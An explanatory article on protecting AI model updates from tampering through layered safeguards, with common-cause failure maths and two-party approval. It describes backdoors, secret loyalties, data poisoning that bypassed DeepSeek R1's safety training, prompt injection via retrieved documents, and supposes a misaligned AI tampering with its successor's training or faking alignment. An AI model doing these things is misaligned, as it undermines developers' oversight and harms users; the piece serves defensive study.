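# Defence in depth for AI model updates: how approval, testing, access control and red-teaming combine to prevent unauthorised changes

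## What is an unauthorised change to an AI model, and where can it be made?

Defence in depth means protecting something with several safeguards, so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. Nuclear engineers and computer security specialists have worked this way for decades, and AI developers have begun to do the same with their models. One danger is that somebody secretly changes a model, and so changes what it does for everyone who uses it.

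A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program whose responses depend on billions of learned numbers, called weights. Ordinary software surrounds the weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before any user's message), filters that block some inputs and outputs, and the serving code that carries messages between users and the model. A model update is a change to any of these, or to the training data or training code used to produce the weights. An update is unauthorised if someone makes it secretly or without the approvals the developer's rules require.

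Under this definition, whether a change is unauthorised depends on how it was made, so a harmful change can still be authorised. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had tested the update, considered some testers' concerns and decided to launch it, which made the change authorised. By contrast, an engineer who bypasses review to fix a real fault has made an unauthorised change, even if every user benefits.

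### The path of an ordinary update

An update begins with data. For pre-training, the long first stage of learning, developers gather text from the public internet, so anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository can publish text that the collection software may pick up. Developers also buy data from vendors and use text that other models have written. Their employees write the filters that remove duplicates and junk, and an employee who can edit a filter can decide what gets through.

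Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and developers do not repeat it for each update. They usually train an existing base model further, which they call post-training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had first tested separately. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The people who can alter post-training are mostly the researchers and engineers who run it, because they choose the examples, the reward signals and the weight each signal carries.

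Users have a little influence here too. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that attackers could get a model to give the answers they want and then rate those answers highly, gradually shifting its behaviour without entering the company's systems.

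A training run saves its weights at intervals in files called checkpoints. Anyone who can write to that storage can edit or replace a checkpoint. This normally means the training team, the administrators of the computing cluster and the automated jobs that run under their accounts. Checkpoints are then tested, which at OpenAI in 2025 consisted of automated evaluations, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. Someone could tamper with the tests or their results. They could also change a checkpoint after it has passed, so that the developer releases a model it has not tested.

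Release engineers then copy the weights to the servers that handle users' requests. After that, the system prompt is the quickest thing to change. OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering update on a Friday and by Sunday judged that it had gone wrong. Staff edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, but they only began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday, and that took around 24 hours. An intruder with access to the prompt could change it just as quickly as the staff did.

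Changes to the software around a model's weights can make a product worse even when the weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. In early March, the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Later that month, it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the code clear it on every turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. In April, a new line in the system prompt limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and one later evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code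 Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that the model's weights were unaffected throughout. Anthropic had intended all three changes, so this was not tampering, but a hostile employee with access to the same prompt and code could have done at least as much harm.

### Keeping a model unaltered and keeping it secret

Security specialists divide their work into confidentiality, availability and integrity. For an AI model, confidentiality means nobody steals or reads protected information, such as the weights or users' messages. Availability means the service keeps running. Integrity means nobody has secretly altered the model, its data or the systems that train and serve it.

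Protecting a model against theft does not automatically protect it against alteration. Stealing a model requires getting a very large file out of the company, but altering one may require inserting only a few lines. Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless to the thief, but it does not help if someone replaces the checkpoint before the company encrypts it. Integrity is also harder to check in AI than in ordinary software. A reviewer can, at least in principle, read malicious code in a program, but cannot simply read a behaviour that a model has learned from doctored examples, because it is spread across the model's weights.

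Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three, because outages cost companies money at once and theft of weights already has a detailed defensive framework from the research organisation RAND, while integrity had no equivalent when they wrote. RAND's later *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) partly supports their argument, though the gap has narrowed. The guide matches each recommended control to known threats. Of its six controls for weights at the release stage, it matches five only to threats of theft or extraction, and the sixth also to a threat about faulty permission checks. However, the explanations beside several of these controls mention tampering, and the guide has a separate family of integrity controls, covering verification, signing and version control, which it applies from design through to operation.

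### Sabotage, subversion and the routes to them

Banerjee and Aarne call it sabotage when an attacker makes a model less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own, or more expensive to run. They think developers would notice this fairly easily because scores on capability tests would fall. The Claude Code episode gives some reason for doubt. The three changes in that case affected different shares of users on different schedules. Although nobody was trying to hide anything, Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem.

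Subversion is the more ambitious attack, in which the attacker makes the model itself serve their purposes. Its crudest form is a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the model looks normal unless a tester happens to use that trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs except when names in the code identify the project as belonging to a particular government department.

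A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the sophisticated form of the term for models that scheme for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger, and they judged that the models of early 2026 were not yet capable of this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into models with public weights, and that these loyalties escape audits that examine only a model's outputs. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kwon and colleagues define the term more widely. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by the research organisation Forethought, explains that Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales. The first runs from a narrow trigger to the model's continuous judgment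 of its situation, and the second from a single fixed action to whatever action the model thinks will help. A loyalty at the narrow end of both scales is close to what Banerjee and Aarne call a backdoor. A proof of concept does not establish whether anyone can yet build a loyalty at the far end of both.

Most ways of subverting a model involve its training data. Data poisoning means planting examples in that data to produce behaviour the developer did not intend. Outsiders can poison pre-training data by publishing text where data collectors will find it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data, and could then use that text to bypass the model's safety training. In experiments, very few documents can be enough, but an outsider cannot control whether they survive filtering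 or have the intended effect.

Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. But an insider can study the filters and write examples designed to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly because the companies expect poison to come from the public internet. Their suspicion is plausible, but they offer no survey of companies to support it.

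Other attackers might leave the data alone and swap the model, training a corrupted one elsewhere and putting its weights in place of the real ones. Banerjee and Aarne take model swaps more seriously than crude edits to the weights, such as setting many of them to zero or adding random noise, which leave visible traces or suddenly raise the model's error rate. An attacker can also swap the system prompt. The new prompt might contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights, in which case neither change would work alone.

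### Who might try

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. They consider nation-states the most likely, given their budgets, their stocks of undisclosed software flaws and their record of attacks on industrial systems, though the risk of exposure holds them back. Insiders are next most likely, with motives ranging from ideology to personal grievance. Terrorist groups might well try, but probably by crudely poisoning public data, with a lower chance of success. The fourth is an AI system whose goals differ from those its developer intended and which tampers with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne think models of early 2026 probably lacked the ability to do this, but companies were already using AI to write code and aimed to automate AI research with it, which would give such a system plenty of opportunity. The list leaves out ordinary cybercriminals because ransom and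 theft pay better. These are judgments about motive and capability, and there are few known attacks to check them against.

The categories overlap. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an engineer or take over the engineer's account, and either way it reaches the dataset with the same permissions as an engineer with a grudge. The term "insider" covers people who misuse their legitimate access, as well as people when someone else controls them or their account.

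Rank also affects what an insider can do. A senior executive may be able to override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need and pressure reviewers. A junior engineer lacks this authority, but works directly with the data and weights and attracts less notice.

### Where defence in depth comes from

"Defence in depth" was originally a military phrase. In the First World War, French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an attack that broke through one line met another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Defense in Depth*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, traces the idea from there to nuclear safety. During the Second World War, the engineers of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, spoke of "lines of defense". They had trained operators,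 sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. They also had a "last ditch" device behind the backup shutdown system, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

The principle of defence in depth was in print by 1957, when a US government study of reactor accidents, which the NRC (2016) quotes, stated that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The term seems to have entered the field in 1958, and in 1965 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission used it in a letter to Congress about civilian reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency later extended the principle beyond equipment. Its *Defence in Depth* also places organisation and human behaviour under "layers of overlapping provisions", so that if something fails, something else compensates before the failure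 does harm.

The best-known illustration of the principle is in *Human error* (2000), where the psychologist James Reason compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open, shut and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. Accidents happen when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes come from what people do on the spot, such as a slip or a broken rule. Others are weaknesses that designers and managers built in without noticing, and these can lie dormant for years.

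Reason's Swiss cheese model was designed for accidents, but tampering is deliberate. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observed that the model's imagery directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. An attacker does not have to wait for the holes in the safeguards to line up, and an insider may know where they are and be able to make one. Safeguards also do not always fail separately. At Chernobyl, an example Reason used, the operators switched off one safety system after another. The value of layering safeguards on a model update depends largely on how independently they fail.

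### The safeguards and a running example

A fictional case shows where each safeguard acts. Ruth prepares examples for supervised fine-tuning at Fernhill, a company that makes a coding assistant. The next update will use 50,000 examples, and someone outside the company is paying Ruth to secretly include 300 altered ones. In these, the assistant writes login code with a subtle flaw whenever the project belongs to a certain bank. Ruth can add and edit examples without help. She cannot start a training run, replace a checkpoint or release a model, but she does not need to, because unsuspecting colleagues will do all three. Defences against theft will not detect the plan, because nothing leaves the company.

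Several safeguards between Ruth and the bank depend on cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for the file. A provenance record is a signed account of the data, code and process that produced the file.

| Safeguard | Where on the path it acts | What it could do about Ruth's examples |
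|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval: a second authorised person must agree | Before a new dataset, training run, prompt edit or release takes effect | A colleague might read the additions and spot the flaw |
| Access control | Wherever data, code, prompts and weights are in storage | Little against the examples themselves, since adding them is Ruth's job, but it can keep her away from the filters and checkpoints |
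| Hashes, signatures and provenance records | From the first version of the dataset to the files on the servers | They tie the examples to Ruth's account and expose later edits to a signed file, but a signature on a poisoned dataset is still valid |
| Tests and audits | On the dataset, on checkpoints and on the finished model | A filter might reject the examples, or a tester might come across the trigger |
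| Monitoring | On employees' activity during development and on the model's behaviour after release | It might flag an odd pattern of edits, or the flawed code once the bank starts to receive it |
| Red-team exercises, in which people with permission attack the system | At any stage, ideally before a real attack | A tester tries the same scheme first, and Fernhill learns which safeguards noticed |

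These positions are only approximate. In RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, eleven of the fifteen families of controls recur at all four stages, from design to operation, because the same safeguard serves a different purpose at each. Maliciously modified data also remains a risk after training, and guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists it as a risk for systems in operation. At Fernhill, the 300 examples could stay in the dataset long after the update that first used them and be used again in the next training run.

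## How much protection does each further safeguard add?

Suppose Fernhill has three safeguards between Ruth's examples and the bank: a colleague's approval, a filter on the dataset and a test of the finished model. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of bad changes it lets through. If the approver misses 10% of bad changes, the filter 20% and the test 30%, and the three work independently, then the joint miss rate, the share that gets past all of them, is the product:

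0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Out of a thousand bad changes, six would get through, compared with a hundred if the approver were the only safeguard. The main argument for layering is that independent failure rates multiply, so several mediocre safeguards can beat one good one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and the single technique is the better choice.

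Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment, starts from the rule that the probability of two items both failing always equals the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. The failures are independent if the second probability is the same whether or not the first item has failed. An analyst can multiply the two separate failure rates only if the failures are independent. If one failure makes the other more likely, the joint rate is higher than the product.

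How much the filter adds to the approver therefore depends on its miss rate among the changes the approver has already missed, not on its overall miss rate of 20%. If this rate is also 20%, the two together miss 2% of bad changes. If it is 90%, because the filter usually misses the same flaws as the approver, they miss 9%, and the filter catches only a tenth of what the approver let through. In the worst case, the filter and the test both miss everything the approver misses, and the joint miss rate of all three stays at 10%. Fernhill could measure each safeguard separately and still not know whether the joint miss rate was nearer to zero or to 10%.

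### Shared causes

Engineers who design safety systems for nuclear plants and oil platforms use the term common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. Rausand divides that reason into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to several items. For example, if one technician wrongly calibrates every sensor on a tank, the calibration error is the root cause, and having the same technician do them all is the coupling factor.

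Rausand advises finding coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. An AI developer could work through the same list. At Fernhill, the engineers might have built the filter and the final test from the same collection of known attacks, so an attack missing from it would get past both. Or one administrator's account might control both the approval system and the test results.

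The simplest way to put a number on shared causes is the beta-factor model. It splits each item's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every similar item at once. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the second group's share of the total. Take *n* similar safeguards that each miss a fraction *p* of bad changes. Shared causes make all of them miss together in a fraction β*p* of cases. Each safeguard also has misses of its own, a fraction (1 − β)*p*, and these are independent, so all *n* coincide only in a fraction ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ of cases. Adding the two gives approximately:

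joint miss rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 10%, β = 10% and three safeguards, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.07%, or 1.07%. Multiplying the three miss rates would give 0.1%, about a tenth as much. The table gives the joint miss rate for safeguards that each miss 10% of bad changes.

| Number of safeguards | Independent (β = 0) | β = 5% | β = 10% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
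| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% | 2.00% |
| Any number | Towards 0% | Never below 0.5% | Never below 1% | Never below 2% |

When β is 10%, the second safeguard removes more than four-fifths of the misses and the third removes about two-fifths of what is left. The fourth hardly changes anything, because nearly all the remaining misses come from shared causes that affect all four safeguards. After the third, improving the safeguards or making them less alike helps more than adding another. Halving either *p* or β would halve the 1% floor.

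In practice, β depends on the equipment and on who is estimating it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β, covering matters such as physical separation, staff training and differences in technology. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the controllers that make decisions, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves and other devices that carry out those decisions.

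Field data have given higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They concentrated on dangerous failures that no automatic check had detected, such as a valve that would not close when tested. They proposed β values of 11% to 20% for equipment that a 2013 handbook had put at 5% to 7%. β was highest for fire dampers, where 23 of 44 dangerous failures belonged to shared-cause events. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared-cause failures in certain groups of equipment. Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic.

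These values apply to valves and detectors, not to code reviewers or backdoor tests. But engineers appear to have underestimated β by a factor of about two, even in an industry with decades of practice, a written standard and a legal duty to keep safety barriers sufficiently independent. AI developers have much less experience of how their safeguards fail, so they have less reason to trust a low estimate.

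The model is also crude. As Rausand points out, it allows an item to fail only alone or together with every other item in its group, so it cannot represent a cause that defeats two safeguards out of four. Nuclear analysts often use more detailed models. The Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of plant data to estimate "alpha factors", which give the share of failure events that involve exactly one item, exactly two, and so on. AI developers have no comparable record, but they can still use β to ask how far a plan depends on its safeguards failing independently.

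Sometimes the shared cause is a single piece of equipment. Hauge and colleagues describe a fire during which several emergency valves closed too slowly. Investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves, which had looked like separate safeguards. Workers had recently overhauled the unit and had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues recommend that analysts list such a unit as a separate possible failure instead of including it in β. For a model update, the equivalent might be the login system that decides who counts as an approver, who may edit the dataset and who may read the logs. If an attacker controls the login system, adding more safeguards that rely on it provides little extra protection.

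Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by removing the root cause, for example by training the technician, or by weakening the coupling, for example by having different technicians calibrate different sensors. They can also use different kinds of equipment for the same job, but Hauge and colleagues note that technicians then get less practice with each kind and may make more mistakes. A developer that buys five unfamiliar scanning tools could have the same problem.

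### Programs written separately

A natural way to make safeguards independent is to have different people build them without talking to each other. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which each team writes its own program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail rarely and independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of programs grows.

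In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating with one another, a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's. Several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than independence would predict. The researchers later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

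Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, running 23 language models between them, and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs, as in 1986, and counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 output bits was wrong.

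More than half of the programs (27) never failed. If the others had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of the million inputs, but this happened on 429. Using different languages or tools did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 had failed on exactly the same inputs.

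Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them all. The models came from several companies but made the same error, and geometry had also caused errors in the students' programs forty years earlier. Ron and colleagues also found a smaller group of failures caused by an ambiguity in the specification. A company's rules can cause the same problem. If Fernhill's policy on harmful training data never mentions subtly weak login code, the approver, the engineer who writes the filter and the tester may all fail to look for it, even if they have never met.

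Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and had each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program mean. The mean for the other 47 is about 173, so a large part of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. No group failed more than 419 times, and the 5,452 groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures each. This suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs, for the same reason. Voting removed almost all the individual mistakes but did not remove the common one when two members of a group shared it. The beta-factor model predicts much the same pattern.

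So the independence assumption failed with both people and machines, but adding programs was still worthwhile. A developer could make the mistake of multiplying miss rates as though the safeguards shared no failures, or of deciding that a second safeguard is pointless because they share some. Both experiments used a single specification and random inputs, so they cannot supply a β for anything else.

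### Hard cases

Safeguards can fail together even if all they have in common is the job they do. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this mathematically for independently built programs in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and the programs will tend to fail on the hard ones. The argument works equally well for safeguards.

Suppose that 80% of bad changes are easy to catch, and no safeguard ever misses them. The other 20% are hard, and each safeguard has a 50% chance of missing any one of them, independently of the other safeguards. Each safeguard then misses 10% of all bad changes. Two safeguards together miss a quarter of the hard changes, which is 5% of all bad changes, while the product rule would give 1%. Three together miss 2.5%, while the product rule would give 0.1%.

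In general, for two safeguards of the same type:

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of difficulty

A change's "difficulty" is the chance that a typical safeguard misses it, and the variance measures how much difficulty varies between changes. The product rule is correct only when the variance is zero, meaning every bad change is equally hard to catch. In the example, the average difficulty is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, giving 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

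This differs from the beta-factor model, in which extra copies soon stop reducing the risk. Here, each further safeguard still halves the remaining risk, so adding one keeps helping, but much less than the product rule predicts. Real safeguards probably have both problems, since some changes are merely hard to catch and others can't be detected by any safeguard of a certain type.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the theory to programs built by different methods. Their version replaces the variance in the formula with a covariance, which measures whether the changes that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If they are, the joint miss rate is again higher than the product of the separate miss rates. If they are instead easy for the other method, the covariance is negative and the two together miss fewer changes than they would if their misses were independent.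 This is the best theoretical reason for combining safeguards that work in different ways, such as a human reader, a signature check and a statistical test, before adding a second copy of any of them.

Tests of checks on AI systems provide some evidence for this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a rule-based check and a model judge missed cases almost independently, while two model judges did not. These tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks.

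Dung and Mai asked a similar question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI system behave as they intend. They judged whether each of seven techniques was vulnerable to each of seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that pretends to share its developer's aims during training.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, so a developer using all three would have far less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would give. By contrast, they found that AI debate and representation engineering complement each other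 well. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. The only condition to which they judged both clearly vulnerable was that a model carries its training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai conclude from this that a technique that fails in unusual conditions can be worth more research than a more reliable one that fails in the usual conditions. The reasoning is sound, but they call their analysis exploratory, and its entries are judgments rather than measurements. If two techniques are marked in the same column, both could fail in that condition, but not necessarily every time or on the same occasion. The techniques are meant to stop a model from acquiring bad aims by accident, which is a different problem from stopping Ruth.

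Still, Fernhill could copy the method with little effort. Its security staff could list the safeguards in rows and difficult conditions in columns: the attacker is a manager, the flaw appears only with a trigger, the logging system is down, the update is urgent. A column in which every safeguard is doubtful would show where to spend money next. The table would not give a joint miss rate, but it would reveal some shared weaknesses that testing each safeguard separately could not.

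### Attackers choose

The calculations so far assume that bad changes arrive at random. An attacker chooses where to make a change, what to change and how often to try, and each choice can raise the true miss rate above the average.

A safeguard protects only the paths it covers. Suppose that changes to Fernhill's training data must pass the three independent safeguards from the first example, which together miss 0.6%, but that edits to the system prompt must pass only one, which misses 20%. An attacker who could use either path would edit the prompt and succeed one time in five. Even a perfect fourth safeguard on the training data would not change this figure. The chance of stopping such an attacker depends on the weakest path, not on the average path or the total number of safeguards.

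*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) works through an example with an insurance company's AI assistant, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements. If a user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's rules, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 6% of attempts get through. If the instruction is hidden in a document that the assistant looks up, 42% get through, mainly because the input filter does not see the document. If the assistant fetches a file that the user has no right to see, the three safeguards stop none of these attempts, but adding access control on the files reduces the share that gets through to 2%. Before that addition, each case had the same three safeguards, so counting them would not have shown how much the protection differed.

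Different attackers can use different paths, and a change on one path may be worth less to them than a change on another. Ruth can edit examples but not the system prompt, so the weak safeguard on the prompt does not help her unless she can take over somebody else's account. Access control can therefore improve protection without catching anything, by reducing the number of paths each person can use. A prompt edit is also easier for the company to read and undo than a behaviour trained into the weights. Fernhill needs to calculate the weakest path separately for each type of attacker and each type of harm.

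An attacker can also choose changes that the safeguards tend to miss. In the example of easy and hard changes, three safeguards together missed 2.5% of all bad changes, but an attacker who can tell which changes are hard will submit only those and get 12.5% of them through. Among the voting programs, the groups of three that failed did so on at most 419 of a million random inputs, about 0.04%, but someone who knew about the circle mistake could pick such an input every time. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks is therefore best read as a lower limit on a well-informed attacker's success rate.

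Finally, an attacker may be able to try again. With a joint miss rate of 0.6%, a single attempt will probably fail, but someone who could make 100 independent attempts without consequences would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The response to a blocked change therefore matters nearly as much as the miss rate. If Fernhill's filter quietly deletes a suspicious example, Ruth can adjust the next one and gradually learn the filter's limits. If the filter reports the example to somebody who investigates, she may get only one or two attempts, though she could still claim that the first was an honest mistake.

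### False alarms

An update gets through only if no safeguard stops it, so adding safeguards stops more bad changes but also more good updates. Suppose Fernhill has four independent checks that each wrongly stop 5% of good updates. Only 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of good updates would pass all four, and the other 18.5% would be stopped. In the insurance example, Darapaneni and colleagues calculated that two filters would wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

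Unlike with misses, it helps if the checks make the same mistakes when raising false alarms. Four checks that all objected to the same 5% of good updates would together stop only that 5%. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because varied safeguards are less likely to miss the same attack but may also object to different harmless updates, stopping more of them in total.

If Fernhill makes 1,000 good updates a year, the four independent checks will stop about 185 of them, and staff will have to decide what to do with each. There may be only one bad update that year, or none. Staff who have cleared a long run of false alarms may clear the real one too, and managers under pressure to release may come to rely on an emergency override, a sanctioned way to skip normal approval when speed matters. If one engineer can clear any alarm alone, all four checks depend on that engineer's judgment, which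 becomes a new shared cause of failure.

One way to stop fewer good updates is to block an update only when at least two checks flag it. With four independent checks, this cuts the share of good updates stopped from 18.5% to 1.4%. But if each check misses 10% of bad changes, it also raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.37%, because a bad change now gets through when only one check flags it. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a bad update or a delay could do. A company might reasonably let a single flag stop a change to the weights, where a hidden behaviour could last for months, but require two for a minor wording change to an error message.

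## What does a second approver catch?

Ruth can edit Fernhill's training data on her own. With two-party approval, she could still prepare her 300 altered examples, but they would not enter the dataset until a second authorised person agreed.

### From request to record

The process starts when Ruth submits a batch of examples, which the system holds without using. She proves who she is with a physical security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop, so an intruder who has stolen only her password cannot complete the request. She also gives a reason, such as "more login code for banking customers". The approver can compare it with the change, and investigators can check it later.

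A colleague, Daniel, then examines the batch and accepts or rejects it using his own key. If he accepts, the system lets Ruth do only what she requested, and the permission expires after about an hour. Without an expiry, approval for one afternoon's work would become standing access, and anyone who took over Ruth's account months later would have it too. The system records the request, the reason, the exact change, the decision and both names in a log that neither of them can edit.

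This can stop some attackers even if Daniel understands nothing about login code. Suppose an outsider has taken over Ruth's laptop, with the key still plugged in, and submits a batch in her name. Daniel can catch this by phoning Ruth to ask whether she sent it. If Ruth herself is the attacker, she will say yes. Fernhill then depends on Daniel spotting the flaw, or on Ruth being deterred because someone will look at the batch and the log will tie it to her.

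A company can require more than one approval. Under k-of-n approval, any *k* of *n* authorised people must agree, for example any two of five. Making *n* larger than *k* lets work continue when people are away. If each approver is available 90% of the time, two named approvers are both available 81% of the time, but at least two out of five are available 99.95% of the time. A higher *k* means an attacker needs more accomplices, stolen accounts or careless approvers, while a higher *n* gives the attacker more people to try.

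Fernhill could also divide the work between an author who prepares a change, a reviewer who approves it and a releaser who puts it into service, and let nobody do two of these jobs on the same change. Ruth could not then approve her own batch, the reviewer could not add an example to it, and the releaser could not release a version the reviewer had not seen. But if the releaser only checks that a review took place, the reviewer is still the only one of the three who has judged the change.

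An administrator who can add a second account of their own to the list of authors and reviewers can approve their own work, so changes to the list also need a second approver. The software must enforce the second-approver rule, because anyone with write access can ignore a written policy. In May 2025, for example, someone got around xAI's review process and changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

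### Dual authorisation in the NIST catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls two-party approval "dual authorization" or "two-person control". NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, includes it in several places. AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve commands and other actions. CM-5(4), which covers changes to a system, also requires both people to have the skills to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and holds them both accountable for the change.

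Under AC-3(2) alone, Fernhill could give the job of second approver to an office manager with the right permissions, but under CM-5(4) it would need somebody who can recognise weak login code. NIST lets the organisation decide which actions or components each control covers, so a developer could require two people to approve changes to its weights but let one person change the system prompt alone.

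NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties among different people to reduce the risk of collusion. Two colleagues are then less likely to approve each other's work out of habit, and a corrupt pair cannot count on working together again. However, rotation can bring in approvers who know the dataset less well. Fernhill would have to train several approvers for each kind of change, which a small team may find hard.

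NIST also tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A separate control, AC-3(10), provides for an emergency override that leaves an audit record and that only certain roles can use, under conditions set in advance. A developer might want one for an urgent fix such as OpenAI's late-night prompt edit in April 2025. Each override skips a safeguard, so somebody should review it afterwards.

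### What Anthropic built, and against whom

Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier model security* made an early case for this kind of control at AI companies. It described a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. Employees instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Large technology companies already worked this way, and Anthropic thought that even AI laboratories without their resources could too.

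By May 2025 the company had built such a system for its model weights, as part of the stronger protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, justify the request and have a second party authorise it when it is made. The permission expires automatically.

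Anthropic also tightened the rules for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It required additional reviews for some changes and a cryptographic signature on every commit (a saved set of changes), and it made particular teams responsible for the most critical parts. To keep work moving, the company used Claude to help review routine changes.

These measures would make some kinds of tampering harder, but Anthropic designed them mainly to prevent theft. The rule on access to weights would not hinder Ruth, who never needs to open a weights file.

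The Level 3 standard also left out the insiders best placed to alter a model. Anthropic classed anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, as a "sophisticated" insider risk. The standard covered only "basic" insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it. Everyone who can make a request under the two-party rule is therefore outside the group that the standard as a whole was meant to stop. The rule may well hinder them, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough.

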